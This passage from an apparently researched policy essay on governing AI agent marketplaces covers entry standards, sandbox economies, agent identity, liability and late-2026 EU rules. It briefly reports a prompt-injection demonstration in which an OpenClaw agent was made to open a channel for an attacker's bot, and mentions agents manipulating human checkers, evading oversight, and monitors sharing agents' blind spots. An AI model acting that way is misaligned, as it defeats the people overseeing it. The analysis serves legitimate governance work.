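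None of these experiments has agents that must wait for approval interact with agents that don't, or makes only some principals liable for what their agents do. Ye and Steinhardt's marketing simulation could be adapted to test the effect of requiring approval. Every agent would run on the same model with the same instructions, but a reviewer would check posts from a randomly chosen group before publication. Researchers could increase the share of unchecked agents from a tenth to nine tenths and see whether the checked agents lose votes, start proposing worse posts, or stop reporting violations.

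## Which arrangements keep shared rules working?

No experiment has compared ways of protecting closely supervised agents from loosely supervised ones. We can still ask which of the four mechanisms described earlier (exploited restraint, approval delay, adverse selection and thinner enforcement) each remedy would remove, and what drawbacks it would have. Financial regulators have tried several of these remedies, and their experience provides some evidence.

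### Minimum rules at the entrance

A gatekeeper is a party that controls entry to a shared environment and can refuse agents that lack required checks. American stockbrokers are gatekeepers under the market access rule, because a client's program can reach an exchange only through a broker. *Regulating DeFi Platforms* (Fletcher, Martinez and Schwarcz, 2026) describes banks, exchanges and clearinghouses in a similar role. Regulators rely on these firms to identify customers, keep records and restrain opportunism.

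*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes that an online marketplace admit AI agents only if they meet minimum safety standards. For example, an agent would need a certificate showing that it can resist manipulation, and authorised overseers would have to be able to stop it. Agents would retake the tests as the tests improved.

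Such a minimum mainly prevents adverse selection and thinner enforcement. In the earlier example, careful sellers left because buyers couldn't tell them from careless ones. If the marketplace admits only sellers that inspect their goods, every item is worth 100 to a buyer, and newcomers don't lower the price. The marketplace can also require every agent to report breaches, so that newcomers don't make cheating safer.

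A binding rule also lasts longer than voluntary restraint. Reid and colleagues point out that if a company tells its agents to use less of a shared resource, other companies' agents take more of it. They conclude that the shared framework has to enforce the limit, for instance through quotas or prices.

A gatekeeper can reduce the harm from approval delay by giving everyone more time. The controls that Reid and colleagues list include a clearance period, during which a principal can still cancel a deal. The manufacturer's agent could then agree on Friday to pay $6,200, and the manager could cancel on Monday. But sellers would pass on the cost. If buyers cancel one deal in five and each cancellation costs the seller $100, sellers need an extra $25 on every completed sale to break even, including sales to buyers who never cancel.

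Entry checks can also keep out people who would have done no harm. Suppose a certificate costs $600 a year and a seller earns $20 on each sale. Only someone with more than 30 sales a year gains by entering. A hobbyist with one motor to sell would stay away, even if the motor was exactly as described. Exempting small sales would help, but an agent could then split a large sale into several small ones.

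A minimum standard does less to stop others from exploiting an agent's restraint, because companies can still set stricter rules for their own agents. If the marketplace lets agents stand firm but the manufacturer tells its agent always to yield, others can exploit that agent.

A platform can impose a minimum standard on its own users, and a regulator can impose one on competing platforms so that agents can't avoid it by switching. Imposing a standard is much harder where there is no gatekeeper. Fletcher and colleagues describe how decentralised finance replaces intermediaries with smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically. No one in that system stands between the customer and the market as a broker does.

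Gatekeepers can also abuse their power. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement needs some central infrastructure, which powerful people or the agents themselves might capture. A marketplace that sells its own shopping agent has a reason to find fault with rival agents, and Perplexity accused Amazon of doing this. The risk is greatest when a marketplace is so large that sellers can't afford to leave.

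### Separate venues and sandbox economies

Another option is to keep closely and loosely supervised agents apart. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. People may build one deliberately, or it may emerge without a plan. Its permeability is how much events inside it affect the outside economy, and vice versa. The researchers expect current trends to produce a large, highly permeable sandbox by accident. A fully permeable sandbox would be no different from agents simply taking part in the human economy.

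A deliberately built sandbox could be more isolated. Agents might trade in their own currency, and people would oversee its exchange for ordinary money, making a crash inside the sandbox less likely to spread. *Distributional AGI Safety* adds controls on information and actions. Agents would get outside data through vetted channels instead of browsing the web, and people would check what agents produced before it affected real systems. Barriers within the sandbox could also, for example, prevent an agent that runs code from directly contacting one that holds data.

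Separating the two groups stops one from exploiting the other's restraint, because agents that always yield never meet agents that push. It can also prevent adverse selection. If careful and careless sellers use different venues, buyers pay 100 in one and 40 in the other. Every seller makes 20 a sale, so nobody has to leave the market. But a careless seller who got into the careful venue would make 80 a sale, so that venue also needs a gatekeeper that can withstand determined attempts to get past it.

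Separation also prevents useful trades. The manufacturer may need a motor that only the hobbyist has. Tomašev and colleagues say a fully sealed sandbox would be useless because its value depends on its links with the outside, but harm can also spread through any link. If a person has to approve everything that crosses the boundary, trades are again delayed while they wait for approval. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that capable agents might overwhelm or manipulate the people who check them.

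An agent can also leave a closed environment without its owner allowing it. Reid and colleagues call this "substrate escape" and cite a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used malicious instructions to make an OpenClaw agent set up a new chat connection. The agent then accepted messages from an attacker's bot through that connection.

A company can isolate its own agents, and a regulator could require agents to be tested in a sealed environment before they do high-risk work. But no single actor controls how permeable the whole agent economy is. A company that connects its agents to outside markets gains new customers, while everyone shares the added risk of a crisis spreading. Separation therefore seems better suited to testing and a few dangerous uses than to ordinary commerce.

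### Identifying agents and their principals

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each agent a unique cryptographic identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. Agents created by other agents would also be traceable to an owner. Citing Chan and colleagues (2025), the paper also calls for records that let overseers trace a harmful outcome back through a chain of agents to the original decision.

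Identification mainly strengthens enforcement. A platform can collect a fine from a known owner, and a cheat can't escape a bad record, or escalating penalties for false reports, by returning under a new name. Identification also hinders Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. On Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, security researchers could confirm only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents per person, according to Reid and colleagues. If a marketplace let each of those agents review sellers, one owner could easily fake a good reputation.

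The main obstacle is that nobody issues these identities on a large scale. Reid and colleagues say the technical standards for digital credentials are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues them to agents. They compare this with Let's Encrypt, which made secure website connections nearly universal by issuing free certificates automatically. A company can identify its own agents but has no incentive to identify a hobbyist's. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body might take on the task with government funding.

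Cancelling an identity is difficult too. Without a central directory, an issuer that cancels a credential can't notify everyone who might rely on it. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this problem but are inconvenient for agents that run for months.

Payment companies have an advantage here because they already know who holds each account. Visa, Stripe and Mastercard launched agent payment systems at about the same time, Mastercard's being Agent Pay. Like the signed mandates in Google's protocol, these systems can help establish who authorised a payment, but they don't show whether anyone watched the agent. They also don't cover actions that involve no payment, such as sending a pull request. Web Bot Auth could identify an agent's operator, but only if the operator chooses to sign the agent's web requests.

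Identifying which agents are supervised doesn't reduce approval delays, and it can help others exploit those agents' restraint. Volvo left its self-driving test cars unmarked to prevent this. Even without a label, a record of an agent's past behaviour may be enough for others to exploit it.

In the earlier example, agents want the same delivery slot, and pushing is worthwhile only if the other side yields more than 80% of the time. Suppose a tenth of agents always yield and the rest yield 60% of the time. A stranger then yields 64% of the time, so pushing isn't worthwhile. Now suppose each agent has a permanent identity, and a shared record shows that one of them yielded in each of its last five encounters. The chance that this agent always yields is now 59%, and the chance that it will yield next time is 84%. Pushing it is therefore worthwhile, even though the record has no entry for supervision.

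A platform could reduce this risk by sharing records of broken promises but not of concessions. Cryptographic methods can also let an agent prove, for example, that it has enough money for a purchase without revealing the account balance. But agents that deal with the same company repeatedly will still learn how that company behaves.

The other drawback is reduced privacy. If every personal agent carries its owner's legal identity, the sites it visits could build a detailed record of that person's life. An issuer could keep owners' names secret and reveal one only in a dispute, but people would have to trust the issuer.

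### Making principals pay

Liability gives a principal a reason to supervise an agent properly but leaves the method up to the principal. Suppose checking a deal costs $2 and reduces the chance of causing someone else a $1,000 loss from 1% to 0.5%. Each check prevents an average of $5 in harm. A principal who has to pay for all the harm therefore saves an average of $3 per check, while one who never has to pay loses $2. Checking saves the principal money only if the principal has to compensate victims for more than 40% of their losses.

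A rule that makes owners pay in full has little effect on an owner who can't. An owner with only $300 to lose saves at most $1.50 by checking, so they still won't check. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose a bond, which an agent would deposit before taking on high-stakes tasks. The agent would lose the bond if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. In this example, a bond of just over $400 would make checking worthwhile, but a victim would still be almost $600 short. Insurance could cover the rest. Insurers could also charge more for riskier agents and refuse to cover those without adequate controls. If a marketplace required insurance, insurers could keep those agents out.

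Liability counteracts weaker enforcement because a victim can seek compensation even if no other agent reports the breach. It also makes guarantees credible, so careful sellers don't lose out to careless ones. But it doesn't speed up approvals, and it may slow them if managers become more cautious.

Liability for clashes also gives little protection to an agent that always yields. A pushy agent that has to pay for any clash has more reason to avoid agents that might stand firm, but it never clashes with an agent that always yields, so it owes that agent nothing. Companies that fear lawsuits may even tell their agents to yield more often. To deter exploitation, the law or the platform would have to compensate agents for yielding as well as for clashes, and yielding would be much harder to prove.

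Even ordinary damage can be hard to trace when agents from several companies contribute to it. Each company may have complete logs of its own agents but no way to combine them with the other companies' logs. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared, tamper-evident log in which each company signs its own entries. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, under which a firm can be held responsible as a single entity instead of its individual employees. This approach works for agents with a common owner, but less well for agents whose owners have never dealt with one another.

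Some harms may be nobody's responsibility. Baronchelli draws on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that someone acting with another person's authority binds that person. By this reasoning, a sale binds the hobbyist if the hobbyist's agent had authority to make it. But nobody authorises the usual prices and terms that emerge from thousands of these deals, including the higher prices that pricing agents can reach without any agreement.

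Legislatures and courts can make principals liable, and a platform can do so through its contracts. In Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive is due to bring strict liability for defective AI systems in late 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's *AI Agents Under EU Law*. Strict liability means a victim doesn't have to prove negligence. Because this law concerns faulty products, it gives developers a reason to make safer agents but doesn't necessarily give owners a reason to watch them.

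### Discretion approved in advance

A company can also reduce its disadvantage on its own, by deciding in advance what its agent may accept, refuse or insist on, and requiring approval only for unusual cases. For example, the manufacturer might let its agent spend up to $7,000 on a part the factory urgently needs, as long as the price is close to that of recent sales. The agent could then buy the motor on Friday.

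This arrangement removes much of the approval delay. If the agent may also walk away or stand firm, others can no longer count on it to yield. The arrangement has no direct effect on adverse selection or thinner enforcement, because buyers still can't tell how carefully a seller checks its goods and newcomers still may not report cheats.

The agent has to know its current limits. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit during the negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. To prevent this, it should check again immediately before committing.

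Some decisions may be too risky to approve in advance. Smith describes February 2026 guidance from the Spanish data protection authority that includes a "rule of 2". Under this rule, an agent should have human oversight if it does all three of the following: processes untrusted input, has access to sensitive data, and takes actions that affect individuals. So a customer service agent that reads strangers' emails and can see private records should ask a person before closing someone's account. If it couldn't see the records, it might be able to act alone.

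The greatest danger is that competition gradually removes useful checks. Suppose two companies compete for 100 deals a month, each worth $50 to the winner. If both require approval, each wins 50 deals and earns $2,500. If one drops its checks, it wins 70 deals and earns $3,000 after paying $500 for the extra mistakes, while its rival earns $1,500. If the rival drops its checks too, each wins 50 deals and earns $2,000 after paying for its extra mistakes. Neither can then restore its checks alone without losing another $500.

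Whether companies drop their checks depends partly on who pays for the resulting mistakes. If the mistakes cost $1,200 a month and each company pays for its own, neither gains by dropping its checks. If each company pays only $500 and its customers bear the other $700, both companies gain by dropping them. Making companies liable for their own mistakes can therefore keep them from dropping their checks, and so can requiring both to keep a common minimum.

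Some approvals add little except delay, so giving an agent more freedom doesn't always weaken oversight. A company that relaxes a check can give the agent better information, as Waymo did after the power cut in San Francisco. The company can also review a sample of the agent's decisions afterwards and restore the check if mistakes increase.

### Who should hold these powers

Reid and colleagues match controls to the three tiers of common governance. Under federated governance, the shared agreement covers matters that no company can handle alone, such as joint tests and disputes. In open environments, a company can either give its agent a narrow task with few tools or join voluntary schemes for identity and reputation.

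They do not recommend legislation, but they identify gaps that voluntary action may not fill. For instance, nobody has the authority to revoke agents' identities across the web or stop a failure that is spreading between platforms. The companies involved might also lack legal protection if they halt their systems together.

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes the most extensive system. It combines market rules with safety standards for individual agents, continuous monitoring and outside regulation, on the assumption that no single layer is reliable. Four layers that each missed 10% of failures independently would together miss only one in 10,000, but they would miss one in ten if a shared weakness made them all miss the same failures. That could happen if AI monitors had the same blind spots as the agents they watched.

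Tomašev and colleagues want safety certificates to command a higher price, to offset the cost and delay of safety checks. That requires buyers to value what the certificate guarantees. Their overall proposal is largely untested, and they designed it for a future in which general intelligence might emerge from many interacting agents, not for today's online marketplaces.

Baronchelli worries more about who would control such a system. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them, whereas Hobbes thought a single sovereign could end disorder. The alternative is to divide the powers among several institutions, as financial markets do. For example, a marketplace might set its own trading rules while an independent body hears complaints and a competition authority investigates prices. Baronchelli's test is whether someone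 harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach anyone with the authority to remedy the harm.

Others would leave more to competition between private rule-makers. *The Past and Future of Exchanges as Regulators*, which concerns stock markets, argues that investors should be able to choose among competing sets of private rules, as they could on the first successful exchanges. It also argues that governments get little feedback when their rules do harm and face no penalty for it. The same argument for competition could apply to AI agents, since careful traders would leave marketplaces with bad rules for those with better ones.

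Competition between marketplaces works well when the people who choose the rules also bear the consequences. It works less well against price-fixing, because sellers might prefer a marketplace that tolerates it while their customers pay the higher prices. Some American brokers also left their clients' orders unchecked until the SEC required all brokers to check them, which is evidence against relying on competition alone.

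Tomašev and colleagues cite one option between the two, a proposal for "regulatory markets" in which government-licensed private auditors and insurers compete to certify that companies meet public safety goals. This could produce better tests than a government would design alone. But if companies choose their own auditors, the government has to check that the auditors aren't competing by being lenient.

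### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the main high-risk areas, which include employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. The European Commission has confirmed that the Act covers AI agents, although the Act doesn't define them, according to ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026). An agent that screens job applicants could therefore fall under the oversight duties, but one that buys or sells spare parts generally wouldn't.

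The duties haven't started yet either. Most of the Act's rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but those for high-risk uses will apply only from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the amendment postponing them entered into force on 27 July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. By October, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

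It is also unclear how a largely autonomous agent could meet the oversight duties. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* calls for standards that address this directly. A longer paper with the same title as Smith's post, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), adds that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, could lead an agent to evade oversight. Requiring someone to supervise an agent would then not be enough unless that person could also tell when the agent was evading them.

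Another duty reaches more agents. Since 2 August 2026, developers have had to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* notes that an agent that talks only to another machine is exempt. If the hobbyist's agent emails a purchasing manager in Europe, the manager should receive a notice, but none is required if it deals only with the manufacturer's agent. Even where the rule applies, the notice does not show how closely anyone supervises the agent.

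Singapore's framework for AI agents, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, has no penalties of its own. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on standards for AI agents, including ways to identify the agents. NIST isn't a regulator, so its standards would bind an agent only if a law, contract or platform required them.

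The table shows how far these measures would reach a hobbyist who lets an agent trade without supervision.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Effect on the hobbyist's agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU human oversight duties | Begin in December 2027 for high-risk uses and August 2028 for regulated products | None for ordinary buying and selling |
| EU duty to disclose AI | In force | Applies when the agent deals with people |
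| Revised EU product liability law | Due in late 2026 | Concerns defects in the agent, not lax supervision |
| Singapore's agent framework | Published guidance | None unless a platform adopts it |
| NIST's agent standards | In development | None unless a platform or law requires them |
| Card companies' agent payment systems | In use | Applies if the agent pays or gets paid through them |

Companies with compliance staff are the most likely to follow voluntary guidance, but their agents are usually already more closely supervised. Rules attached to something an agent needs, such as a payment or access to a stock exchange, can also bind agents whose owners have never read any guidance. But an agent that enters its owner's saved card details on an ordinary checkout page may look just like the owner, in which case the payment company's rules for agents don't affect it.
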